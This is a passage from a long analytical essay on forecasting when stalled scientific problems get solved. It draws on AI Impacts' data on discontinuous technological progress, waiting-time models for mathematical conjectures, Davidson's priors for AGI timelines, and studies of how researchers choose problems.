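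Another 53 events caused jumps that were smaller or not robust. Twelve trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large, robust jump. On average, a trend had about one such jump per thousand years. These jumps made up 1.4 per cent of the new data points in the average trend but about 14 per cent of its progress.

These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for jumps. It gathered about ninety suggestions from friends, readers and online questions, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. Discover magazine reported that the group would pay $50 to $500 for a strong example. For each technology, the researchers favoured measures that seemed likely to have jumped. Grace therefore says that the 32 per cent could at best serve as an upper bound, and the same reasoning applies to the other rates. The bound is only rough, because the researchers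 studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period.

Even the upper bound of 0.1 per cent a year gives a single trend only a 1 per cent chance of a large jump in the next decade. At that rate, someone who followed a hundred such trends would expect to see about one jump every ten years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) called the base rate "extremely low". By 2020 Grace thought jumps were more common than that, partly because the researchers kept finding them where they had not been looking.

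Jumps were much more common in product features, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures. The 16 product-feature trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, including small and doubtful ones, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Critical temperature is in the second group, so its four jumps are unusual.

### Does a jump announce faster progress?

The record for critical temperature rose from about 4 K in 1911 to 35 K in 1986, or 0.41 K a year. YBCO then took it to 93 K within a year:

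$$\frac{93-35}{0.41}-1\approx 140\text{ years}.$$

This rate already includes the unexpected rise of 1986, so the jump would look even larger against the slower pace up to 1973.

Grace noticed that jumps tend to go with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace suggests that someone who sees a jump should therefore expect more fast progress, though this was a quick observation that needed checking. The 14 out of 15 figure measures how often a change of pace comes with a jump, but a forecaster who has just seen a jump needs to know how often a change of pace follows. Of the 20 trends with jumps, six had no sharp change of pace that coincided with a jump.

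Superconductivity is one of the main examples. AI Impacts calculates that the record temperature rose by 5.7 K a year after YBCO, up from 0.41 K a year. If the faster pace had continued from 133 K in 1993, the record in 2026 would be 321 K, or 48 °C. The ambient-pressure record is actually 151 K, according to Conover, only 18 K higher than in 1993. That is a rise of about 0.55 K a year, close to the pace before 1986. If the pressure-quench result behind the 151 K record does not hold up, the record has not risen since 1993.

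The rate of 5.7 K a year almost certainly includes a high-pressure material. AI Impacts measured it from 1986 to its last data point, and its graph ends in 2015 with sulfur hydride, which superconducts at 203 K but needs more than a million atmospheres of pressure. A rise from 35 K to 203 K over those 29 years averages 5.8 K a year. At ambient pressure, the average over the same period is only 3.4 K a year. Progress was also less steady than either average suggests, since the ambient-pressure record rose 98 K in the seven years to 1993 and then stopped rising.

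Other trends also slowed after a burst. Egyptian builders followed the Pyramid of Djoser with four more record-breaking pyramids in about a century, the last of them 146.5 metres tall, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. But some accelerations lasted. The brightest artificial light improved by about half a per cent a year before the argon flash of the 1940s, then by an average of 90 per cent a year for 65 years, mostly through lasers. A jump is a reason to expect rapid progress in the next few years, but the data do not show how long it will last.

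### Why trends jump, and which jumps people could foresee

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a jump that came from a new physical effect. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of it. This figure doubled less than twice between about 800, when gunpowder was the best explosive, and the early 1940s. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, but by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 it was 5 million times as effective. The 1945 jump amounted to more than eleven doublings, which would have taken nearly 7,000 years at the old pace of one doubling every six centuries.

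AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* argues that explosive power jumped suddenly because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. Better chemicals could not have closed that gap gradually. People often attribute the suddenness instead to the chain reaction, which starts only when there is enough fissile material in one place. Past records of explosive power did not show that a jump was coming, so anyone hoping to foresee it had to follow nuclear physics. Physicists mostly came to believe that such weapons were plausible from about 1939.

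The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was a different kind of jump, because it followed 16 years of steady improvement in aeroplanes. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the shortest crossing is about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, but this didn't affect the transatlantic speed record until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber at about four times the speed of the best liner.

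Missiles had to pass a similar threshold, and here simple physics gives the size of the jump. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts like a thrown ball, so it can go a long way only if it goes fast. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45° with a range of $R$ travels horizontally at

$$u=\sqrt{\frac{gR}{2}},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles, $u$ is about 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft to have crossed the Atlantic by 1945 averaged 288 knots, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*. Any missile that could reach the other side would therefore beat the record more than twentyfold.

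An observer who plotted only the speed of Atlantic crossings would not have foreseen either jump, but one who also followed the range of aeroplanes and rockets could have seen a jump coming and estimated its size. The date was harder to predict. The Wrights increased their longest flight more than a hundredfold between 1903 and 1905, and at that pace somebody would have flown the Atlantic in about 1907. The *Daily Mail*'s large prize for the first crossing was a useful clue, but the war delayed the contest.

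Other jumps happened because somebody decided to spend the money. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that size was a good idea. Its owners never filled its holds. The Paris Gun fired shells 42 km into the air to frighten Parisians, and Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time but not worth building. After the first Atlantic telegraph cable failed in 1858, the second took eight years, mostly because its promoter, Cyrus Field, could not raise the money. Brunel's and Field's plans were not secret, but no trend line would have revealed them.

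The US government's atomic bomb project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the government may have spent so much because physicists could already see a huge gain ahead, so the sudden spending may not explain the jump. A small annual budget would have made little sense if a bomb needed a vast effort before it worked at all.

These mechanisms match the explanations of stalls fairly closely. Steady gains in range are hidden progress if we measure only the speed of an Atlantic crossing, and the long wait for the second telegraph cable was mostly due to a lack of effort. YBCO fits neither pattern, because researchers found it by moving their search to a new family of materials.

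### Disputes over the measurements

Whether nuclear weapons were a jump depends on the measure. AI Impacts estimates that in 1920 a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 2014 dollars. One of the first atomic bombs cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 including development, so there was no clear improvement in price. A possible reason, according to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, is that people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and there are usually many small ones to find, so those measures may rise smoothly.

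How much the first Atlantic telegraph improved on ships depends just as much on the choice. It carried 98 words in 16 hours, while the fastest ships took over a week to cross. The cable was much faster for a short message but slower than a ship for anything over about 1,400 words.

A reader of Korzekwa's essay on technological advances objected that analysts can make jumps like the atomic bomb disappear by choosing a convenient measure and time window. The objection is fair, but people can also invent measures that jump. AI Impacts tried to exclude these, along with measures nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. It also emphasises the number of events rather than the number of trends, since one event can show up in many similar trends. For the bomb, price per ton and power per unit of weight are both accurate measures, and which one matters depends on the question.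 Price per ton would interest someone with a fixed budget for explosives, while power per unit of weight determines whether one aircraft can destroy a city.

The shape of the earlier trend can matter even more. AI Impacts treated most trends as linear or exponential and did not usually look for a better curve. If critical temperature grew exponentially from 1911 to 1986, it grew by just under 3 per cent a year. The step from 35 K to 93 K then equals only 33 years of earlier progress, and YBCO drops off the list of large jumps. A straight line seems the better choice because the record did not curve upwards before 1986. It rose 12 K in the thirty years to 1941 and only 7 K in the next 32. The bomb is a large jump either way, but a straight line describes progress in explosives poorly, since it would make the bomb equal to nearly 4 million years of earlier progress.

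The *Great Eastern* is a more doubtful case. AI Impacts used Royal Navy ships as a stand-in for all ships, and their size had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that becomes vertical at a certain date. By that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. But the curve also implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, so a forecaster would have had good reason to distrust it.

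Many of the records are also sparse. The Pyramid of Djoser counts as a jump because the tallest known structures had grown only from 5 to 13 metres over the previous seven thousand years, but archaeologists could easily have missed some structures from that period. The researchers subjectively judged 48 of their 63 events not to be robust, often for reasons like this. Ten of the 15 robust events were large, and four of those ten come from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic. Grace expected many small errors and would not have been surprised if further checking changed one or two of the ten large events, but would have been surprised if it changed more than three.

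Few people seem to have extended the data since 2020. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere separately surveyed 50 technologies and judged that between 4 and 12 of them had advanced by a big jump. That is 8 to 24 per cent, lower than AI Impacts' 32 per cent, as expected from a less selective sample. But Sempere relied on reading about each technology rather than on measured trends. AI Impacts replied that it had already investigated eight of the technologies on Sempere's list. It had found jumps in only three, while Sempere considered seven of the eight to be plausible big jumps and the other a possible one. Histories of technology may make progress look more sudden than it was, although AI Impacts could also have missed jumps in measures for which it had no data.

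Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump of even ten years. The rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead. But the contest had started in 2010, so the researchers had just two years of earlier results to estimate the trend from.

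## Waiting-time data: what years of failure say about the years ahead

Forecasters can't use trend data for an unproved conjecture or a missing theory, because there is no number to plot. They can instead compare how long the problem has been open with how long similar problems took to solve. Mathematics has the best records for this, since a conjecture usually has a known date of origin and a proof ends the wait.

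### A chance of about 1 per cent a year

In December 2010 Arbesman and Courtland estimated in *New Scientist* that P versus NP, a problem about the limits of computers, had roughly a 50 per cent chance of being solved by 2024. They based this on how long 18 earlier problems had taken to solve. Readers objected that the sample included only solved problems, so it left out the ones that were taking longest.

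Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, repeated the exercise with open problems included. They took about 160 conjectures from a Wikipedia list and looked for the year each was stated and, if it had been settled, the year that happened. Of the 144 they could date, 60 had been settled by January 2012 and 84 were still open.

The number of new conjectures on the list had grown by about 2 per cent a year, enough to triple it every 55 years. Most of the conjectures are therefore fairly recent, and one posed in 1980 could not have waited more than 32 years by 2012. If $f(\tau)$ is the true distribution of waiting times $\tau$, and the supply of conjectures grows at a rate $a$, the waiting times of the solved ones follow

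$$P(\tau)\propto e^{-a\tau}f(\tau).$$

Suppose that $a$ is 0.02 and every open conjecture has a 1 per cent chance of being solved each year. The average wait for a solution is then 100 years, but the average among conjectures already solved is only 33 years. A forecaster who looks only at solved problems can therefore be far too optimistic.

The ratio of solved to open conjectures is a better guide. If the hazard rate is a constant $\lambda$, that ratio settles at $\lambda$ to $a$. Hisano and Sornette dropped the waits of less than 20 years, hoping to be left with more complete data, and fitted their models to 42 solved and 80 open conjectures. These numbers imply

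$$\lambda=0.02\times\frac{42}{80}\approx 0.01.$$

Their simulations also gave a rate of 0.01 a year. At that rate, half of all conjectures would be solved within 69 years, compared with the 117 years Bergal got from AI Impacts' collection.

The data do not show that the rate is constant. Hisano and Sornette tried three other types of curve and found no significant difference in how well they fitted. One was a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. With their parameters, its hazard rate is about 1 per cent a year after both 10 and 50 years, but 0.6 per cent after 200. A forecaster therefore cannot tell from this data set whether very old conjectures have become less likely to be settled.

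They also had no count of mathematicians, so they used world population, which grew at 1.8 per cent a year. They said this probably understates how fast the profession grew. If the number of mathematicians grew faster than the number of conjectures, each open conjecture received more attention over time and should have become more likely to be solved. A flat rate would then mean that something offset the extra attention, perhaps that the easier conjectures had already been solved. Hisano and Sornette concluded that the growth in mathematicians essentially hides the true distribution of waiting times.

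Conjectures proved within a few years rarely become famous enough for an encyclopedia, so the list probably omits many short waits. The 1 per cent figure therefore describes conjectures that had already lasted long enough to attract notice. A new conjecture may have a much better chance of being proved in its first decade.

### The forecast for P versus NP

P is the set of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the set whose answers it can check quickly. A completed Sudoku is easy to check, but filling one in can take a long time. The question of whether the two sets are the same dates from 1971. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) calls it the most important problem in its field and completely out of reach.

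Hisano and Sornette put the chance of a solution by 2024 at 41 per cent. They wrote that they had combined the 1 per cent rate with the growth in the number of mathematicians, but the constant rate gives the same figure by itself over the 53 years from 1971:

$$1-e^{-0.01\times 53}=0.41.$$

If the rate had started at 1 per cent in 1971 and grown by 2 per cent a year, the result would have been 61 per cent.

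A more serious mistake is to start the count in 1971. By 2012 everyone knew that the problem had survived its first 41 years, so only the remaining 12 could still produce a solution. Counting from 1971 is like quoting to a 70-year-old the chance that a newborn baby will die before the age of 82. With the same constant rate, the forecast should have been

$$1-e^{-0.01\times 12}=0.11.$$

Nobody settled the problem by 2024. The probability of that outcome was 89 per cent under the corrected forecast and 59 per cent under the original, so it favours the correction by only about three to two. The arithmetic behind the correction is a much better reason to prefer its 11 per cent chance that the problem would be settled by then.

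P versus NP was still open at the end of November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026) warned in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that a solution could threaten the security of bank transactions. A few days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released an AI-produced proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. Researchers had treated it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* by Scott Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who has long written about P versus NP. Two days later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

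Varun Kanade of Oxford is more cautious and thinks P versus NP still needs new mathematical methods, according to 张 (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. One way to prove P ≠ NP would be to show that some problem in NP needs logic circuits that grow faster than any power of the input size. Before that November, the best results for general circuits showed only that they must grow in proportion to the input. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that researchers then noticed a slightly stronger bound in an OpenAI paper, but that independent specialists have yet to confirm it. Even if the bound is correct, it is far weaker than this kind of proof would need.

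A forecaster who keeps to the constant rate must ignore all of this and give the next ten years a 10 per cent chance, the same as in 1971. A constant rate suits a large pool of similar problems, or a single problem when the forecaster knows only what kind of problem it is. It stops working when something changes the odds for many problems at once. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that a proof of the hypothesis, posed in 1859, came three days before the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. If each famous problem had an independent 1 per cent chance a year, two of them would very rarely be solved in the same week.

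### Several prerequisites

The hazard rate need not be constant even if nothing about the world changes. Suppose that a problem needs five prerequisites, all of which people are already working on. Each one arrives independently after an average of 20 years, with a constant hazard rate of 5 per cent a year, and the solution follows as soon as the last one is in place. The chance that a given prerequisite has arrived by year $t$ is $1-e^{-t/20}$, so the chance that all five have is

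$$F(t)=\left(1-e^{-t/20}\right)^5.$$

The chance that the problem has been solved is 1 per cent by year 10, 10 per cent by year 20 and 48 per cent by year 40. If it is still unsolved, the chance of a solution in the next year rises from 0.4 per cent at year 10 to 1.7 per cent at year 20 and 3.6 per cent at year 40. This yearly chance never exceeds 5 per cent, because in the later years there is nearly always just one prerequisite still missing. Anyone who watches only for the solution sees no progress in forty years, although the yearly chance has risen about ninefold since year 10.

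An observer who knows which prerequisites have arrived can forecast much better. Ten years in, someone who watches only the main problem should give it a 9 per cent chance of being solved in the following decade. Someone who knows that four of the five prerequisites have arrived should say 39 per cent, and someone who knows that none has should say 1 per cent. The model therefore suits problems for which specialists can list what is missing and agree when each item has been achieved. Pankove's two goals for gallium nitride were such a list.

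Whether the prerequisites can be worked on at the same time matters as much as how many there are. If work on each of the five can begin only when the one before it is finished, the average wait rises from 46 years to 100, and the chance of success by year 40 falls from 48 per cent to 5. Real technologies combine both arrangements. Asterisk's *The universal tech tree* describes a map of more than 1,550 technologies, each linked to the earlier ones it came from. Many came from several technologies that developed side by side, and those in turn depended on earlier ones.

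### How long inventions wait once they are possible

In the five-prerequisite model, somebody finds the solution as soon as the last prerequisite arrives. Brian Potter's study tests that assumption, using Claude's estimates of when each of 166 inventions first became possible.

Most of the inventions appeared soon after they became possible, but about 18 per cent, or some 30, came more than a century later. Marginal Revolution describes the Jacquard loom and canning as late, though not as late as the stethoscope or general anaesthesia.

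A single constant hazard rate does not explain why most inventions had short gaps and a sizeable minority had very long ones. For 18 per cent of inventions to wait more than a century, the rate would have to be about 1.7 per cent a year, and half of all inventions would then wait more than 40 years. It seems more likely that many people were looking for some inventions, which arrived quickly, while hardly anyone was looking for the others. If so, an invention that has been possible for 50 years and still does not exist probably belongs to the neglected group, and its chance of being invented in the next year is lower than that of one that became possible last year.

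This is only as reliable as Claude's dates, which can be wrong in either direction. If Claude overlooks a prerequisite, it will set the earliest possible date too early and make the gap look too long. Marginal Revolution notes that some ideas once thought overdue turned out to have needed precursors. The longest gaps are the most suspect, since a single missed prerequisite could account for a century. But because Claude knows how each invention eventually worked, it may also treat whatever the inventor happened to use as essential and miss an earlier route to the same result, which would make the gap look too short.

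Readers can check the reasoning for individual inventions in Potter's published outputs, but the outputs do not provide an error rate. To estimate one, historians would have to date a random sample of the inventions without seeing Claude's answers. Until someone does this, the broad pattern of many short gaps and some long ones deserves more confidence than the 18 per cent figure.

### Laplace's rule

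Potter's inventions suggest that failure can be informative even if each problem's chance of being solved in a given year never changes. A forecaster often doesn't know whether a problem is easy or hard, and each year without a solution makes it more likely that the problem is hard. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a formula for this kind of learning. He asked how likely someone should think it is that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far.

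For a research problem, suppose there is some fixed chance $p$ of a solution each year, and that before work began every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely. The chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Averaging over all values of $p$, the chance that the next $m$ years also bring no solution is

$$\frac{\int_0^1(1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1(1-p)^{n}\,dp}=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1},$$

so the chance of a solution within those $m$ years is

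$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

By the end of 1956, physicists had failed to explain superconductivity for 45 years. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of an explanation was 1/47, or about 2 per cent, in 1957 and 10/56, or 18 per cent, within ten years. More generally, under this rule a problem that has lasted $n$ years has an even chance of lasting about $n$ more.

The table shows the chance of a solution in the next ten years under each of the three models. The constant rate is 1 per cent a year, and the last column is for an observer who cannot see whether any of the five prerequisites has arrived.

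| Years of failure so far | Constant rate | Laplace's rule | Five prerequisites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 91% | 1% |
| 20 | 10% | 32% | 20% |
| 40 | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| 80 | 10% | 11% | 38% |

The number of years alone cannot tell a forecaster which model to use.

The 91 per cent for a new problem is absurd. Someone who applied Laplace's rule in 1911 would have been almost sure that superconductivity would be explained by 1921. Counting in months instead of years makes the error worse, raising the figure for the same decade to 99 per cent. By 1956, the rule gives 18 per cent for the next decade with either unit. Laplace's rule is therefore useless for new problems, but it suits old ones that people have worked on at a fairly steady pace and for which there is no good set of past cases.

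### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, adapts Laplace's rule to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much work had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI. He asks how likely this person should think it is that AGI will be built by a given year.

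Laplace's rule gives 20 per cent for the period from 2021 to 2036. Davidson rejects this, because the rule starts by giving the very first year of research a 50 per cent chance of success. He replaces the 50 per cent with a smaller number, $1/X$, chosen from the record of other technologies. In the simplest version, the chance of success within $m$ more years after $n$ failures becomes

$$\frac{m}{X+n+m-1}.$$

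With $X=2$ this is Laplace's rule again. Davidson considered several reference classes, including ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and chose an $X$ between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as the central value. Setting $X=300$ gives a 4 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

Past failure has little effect on this result. The 64 years without AGI lower the chance for the next year from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries would have expected those failures anyway, so the failures are weak evidence of how difficult AGI is. A very low forecast has to come mainly from believing, before research began, that the problem would take hundreds or thousands of years.

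The formula so far counts every year equally, although far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, or in the computation used to develop the largest systems. He expected both to grow quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain many more trials than a typical stretch of the past. The table gives his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036. The low, central and high columns correspond to an $X$ of 1,000, 300 and 100.

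| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

To get a single answer, Davidson gave each kind of trial a weight of 30 per cent and left 10 per cent for the possibility that AGI cannot be built. The resulting probability of AGI is about 8 per cent by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent, and about 20 per cent by 2100. He chose the weights by intuition and admits that other people would get different results from the same method.

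The sharpest criticism concerns the starting probability. A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the report, called the method useless because AI research had no clear first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability of success. Davidson defends the method by saying that the trials are only a way to produce a probability curve for how much time, labour or computation AGI will take, and that one could write down the same curve directly without believing in them. This answers the objection that research does not consist of separate attempts, but the choice of $X$, which affects the result more than anything else, is still just as subjective.

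Another reader, commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, pointed out that the same starting point should apply to mind reading, accurate ten-year forecasts and other ambitious technologies. With $X=300$, about 18 per cent of such projects should succeed in their first 64 years. A historian could check this against a list of projects that scientists announced in, say, 1950, as long as the list included the forgotten ones.

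A third objection implies that AGI will arrive sooner. If the number of people who care about its timing keeps doubling until it arrives, about half of them will live during the last doubling, so a typical person who asks when AGI will arrive should expect a short wait. But people could have made the same argument at every earlier doubling, and it uses no evidence about what AI systems can do.

Davidson deliberately left out that kind of evidence too. His isolated forecaster never learns whether AI systems have improved, so hidden progress cannot raise the estimate. He meant the 8 per cent as a starting point for people to revise using what they knew about AI. The method suits goals for which effort has changed greatly over time, because counting years would give too much weight to the early decades, when few researchers worked on them.

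### Using what specialists know

At the end of 1956, weeks before the theory of superconductivity arrived, the constant rate gave a 10 per cent chance of a theory within ten years, and Laplace's rule gave 18 per cent. Bardeen had already drawn his slide with the one missing link. If four of five prerequisites had arrived and the last would take 20 years on average, the chance was 39 per cent. The 20 years is arbitrary, and Cooper's result that autumn was a good reason to choose a shorter time.

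A list of missing prerequisites can also mislead. If asked in 2012 what a proof of bounded prime gaps still needed, a number theorist would probably have named a way past $\theta=1/2$, but Maynard soon proved the result without one. When specialists disagree about what is missing, they can offer a forecaster less than Bardeen could in 1956, and the number of years the problem has gone unsolved, adjusted for effort, may be a better guide.

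## Studies of how researchers choose, ignore and return to problems

Waiting times do not show why a problem has lasted. Some economists and sociologists have looked for causes in how scientists choose topics, defer to leaders and overlook each other's work. Their studies cover far more people than any case history, but none directly measures whether stalled problems get solved. They count papers, citations, grants or links between molecules, and a field can produce many of these without solving anything.

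Controlled experiments are rare in this research, but *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports one. Groups of data scientists tried to improve their solutions to complex statistical problems in 16 competitions, and the researchers varied how efficiently information could travel within each group. The groups with less efficient communication consistently found better solutions, probably because people who immediately see the best answer so far all work on improving it and stop trying others. This supports the idea that a community can get stuck searching in the wrong place, though a competition is much smaller and shorter than a research stall.

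### When a leading scientist dies

Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They studied fields whose leaders had died early, because an early death, especially a sudden one, removes a leader for reasons unrelated to the state of the field. Simply comparing fields with and without dominant leaders would prove little, since the fields may differ in many other ways.

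Azoulay and his co-authors identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. For each paper that a scientist's laboratory published in the last five years of the scientist's life, they used an algorithm to find closely related articles, and treated each set of articles as a small subfield. Ira Herskowitz, for example, died in 2003, and the algorithm found 72 articles related to his 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores. This gave 3,076 subfields that had lost a leader. They compared these with 31,142 subfields of eminent scientists who were still alive, matched on journal, year, citations and the scientist's age.

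After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer articles in the subfield than expected from the comparison. Everyone else published 8.6 per cent more, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 15 per cent. Within five years the gain had made up for the loss, so the death mainly changed who did the work and which ideas they used. Most of the additional authors were new to the subfield. They worked on its mainstream questions but relied on research from outside it.

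| Articles by people who had never worked with the scientist | Change after the death |
|---|---|
| All articles | +9% |
| Most cited 1 per cent | +38% |
| Least cited quarter | −3% (could be chance) |
| Scientist more cited than the median | +13% |
| Scientist less cited than the median | +4% (could be chance) |

Leaders rarely kept outsiders out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on a panel that judged grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders stay away because they are reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. Outsiders also seemed to enter a subfield less often if the leader's collaborators sat on grant panels or if the subfield was unusually close-knit. These are only correlations, however, and some of the differences between subfields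 could be due to chance.

This is the best evidence that established researchers can keep useful ideas out of a field, and it supports the explanation that problems stall because people search in the wrong place. But the effect is modest. The newcomers' articles did not overturn earlier work, and the newcomers wrote correspondingly less in other subfields, so total scientific output did not rise. The results may not apply to physics that needs expensive shared equipment, or to mathematics, where people often work alone. A field's habits can also narrow a search even when no living leader defends them, as Matthias's rules probably did for superconductors.

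### Safe experiments

Scientists may also avoid unfamiliar topics because familiar ones are better for their careers. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) treated biomedical knowledge as a network of molecules linked by their relationships. They used millions of articles from 30 years to see which links scientists chose to investigate, then compared these choices with other search strategies. According to Ball's *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*, they measured efficiency by how many experiments it takes to find a given share of the links now known.

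Rzhetsky and colleagues found that scientists stay close to central, well-studied molecules and that this slows discovery, especially in mature fields. Scientists did the opposite of what team member James Evans had expected, he told Inside Science. He had thought they would begin with the important molecules and take more risks once those experiments yielded less. A companion study of 6.4 million papers found that work on established connections was six times as common as work that might open new territory. An unusual paper was more likely to have a high impact, but IFLScience quotes the study's conclusion that this extra reward "does not compensate for the risk of failing to publish".

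A small calculation shows how sensible individual choices can add up to a poor search. Suppose that approach A has a 50 per cent chance of being the right one and approach B has a 10 per cent chance, and that they can't both be right. A team on the right approach succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Nine teams already work on A, and a tenth has to choose. Its own chance of success is

$$0.5\times 0.3=15\%$$

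with A and only 3 per cent with B. But if the tenth team joins A, it matters to the field only when the other nine fail, so it raises the chance that anybody solves the problem by

$$0.5\times 0.7^9\times 0.3\approx 0.6\%.$$

Choosing B would raise it by 3 per cent, five times as much. A team that makes the sensible choice for itself therefore makes the eleventh-hour breakthrough less likely.

Ball says scientists could avoid repeating experiments if they published all their findings, including negative ones. This is compatible with Brackbill and Centola's result that less efficient communication helps, because news of a failure sends people elsewhere, while news of the best solution so far attracts them to it.

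The network study fits the explanation that researchers looked in the wrong place. The same incentives can also cause neglect, as when most groups abandoned gallium nitride. The study's measure of efficiency can include only links that somebody eventually found, so it misses links that scientists still overlook. It also counts all links equally, although the discovery that a small molecule could bind to KRAS mattered more than thousands of routine findings. A strategy that finds links faster in the model might not have produced a KRAS drug sooner.

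### Papers that nobody cites for decades

Sometimes a useful result is already in print but the people who need it do not know about it. Researchers call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if others ignore it for years and then suddenly cite it often. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for such papers among 22 million from more than a century. They gave each one a score,

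$$B=\sum_{t=0}^{t_m}\frac{\ell_t-c_t}{\max\{1,c_t\}},$$

where $c_t$ is the number of citations in year $t$ after publication and $t_m$ is the year when citations peak. The line $\ell_t$ runs straight from the citations in year 0 to the peak, so a paper scores highly if its citations stay far below that line for a long time. A paper with no citations for its first 50 years and 100 in the next would score 2,450. If it had received ten a year during the wait, it would score only about 220.

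The highest score belongs to a 1906 paper by Herbert Freundlich on how substances stick to surfaces, which did not attract wide attention until 2002. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what statisticians now call principal component analysis also went without wide attention until 2002. William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a recipe for graphite oxide in 1958, and its citations began to rise sharply in 2007, three years after physicists first isolated graphene, a related material. Scores vary continuously from ordinary papers to these extremes, so no clear line separates sleeping papers from the rest. According to *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), a medical paper with few or no citations in its first five years has only about a one in a thousand chance of becoming a strong case.

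Researchers in other disciplines often revive these papers. About 80 per cent of the thousand highest-scoring papers received at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own field. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of a social network went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, until researchers used it to test methods for finding communities in networks. Ke and colleagues do not settle what generally causes such revivals.

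The dates suggest that broad changes in science account for many of these late rises in citations. Of the 15 papers with the highest scores, 11 began their rise between 1997 and 2007, although they were published between 1901 and 1958. Several deal with surfaces, droplets or tiny particles, which attracted far more researchers as nanotechnology grew. Online searching may also have made old papers easier to find. A late rise can therefore mean that researchers on a new topic needed the result, which fits a missing prerequisite, or that people could have used it earlier but overlooked it. Citation counts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and they omit results that researchers learn from textbooks and use without citing the original.

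### Simultaneous discoveries

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. If several people reach the same result at about the same time, none of them was indispensable, and the necessary ideas and tools must have been available. The isotope effect in superconductors fits this well, since Serin's group and Maxwell found it independently once separated isotopes were available.

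A list of simultaneous discoveries is weaker evidence for the missing-prerequisite explanation than it seems. It leaves out discoveries that only one person made, so it cannot show how common simultaneous discovery is. Also, some pairs of inventors made similar things rather than the same thing.

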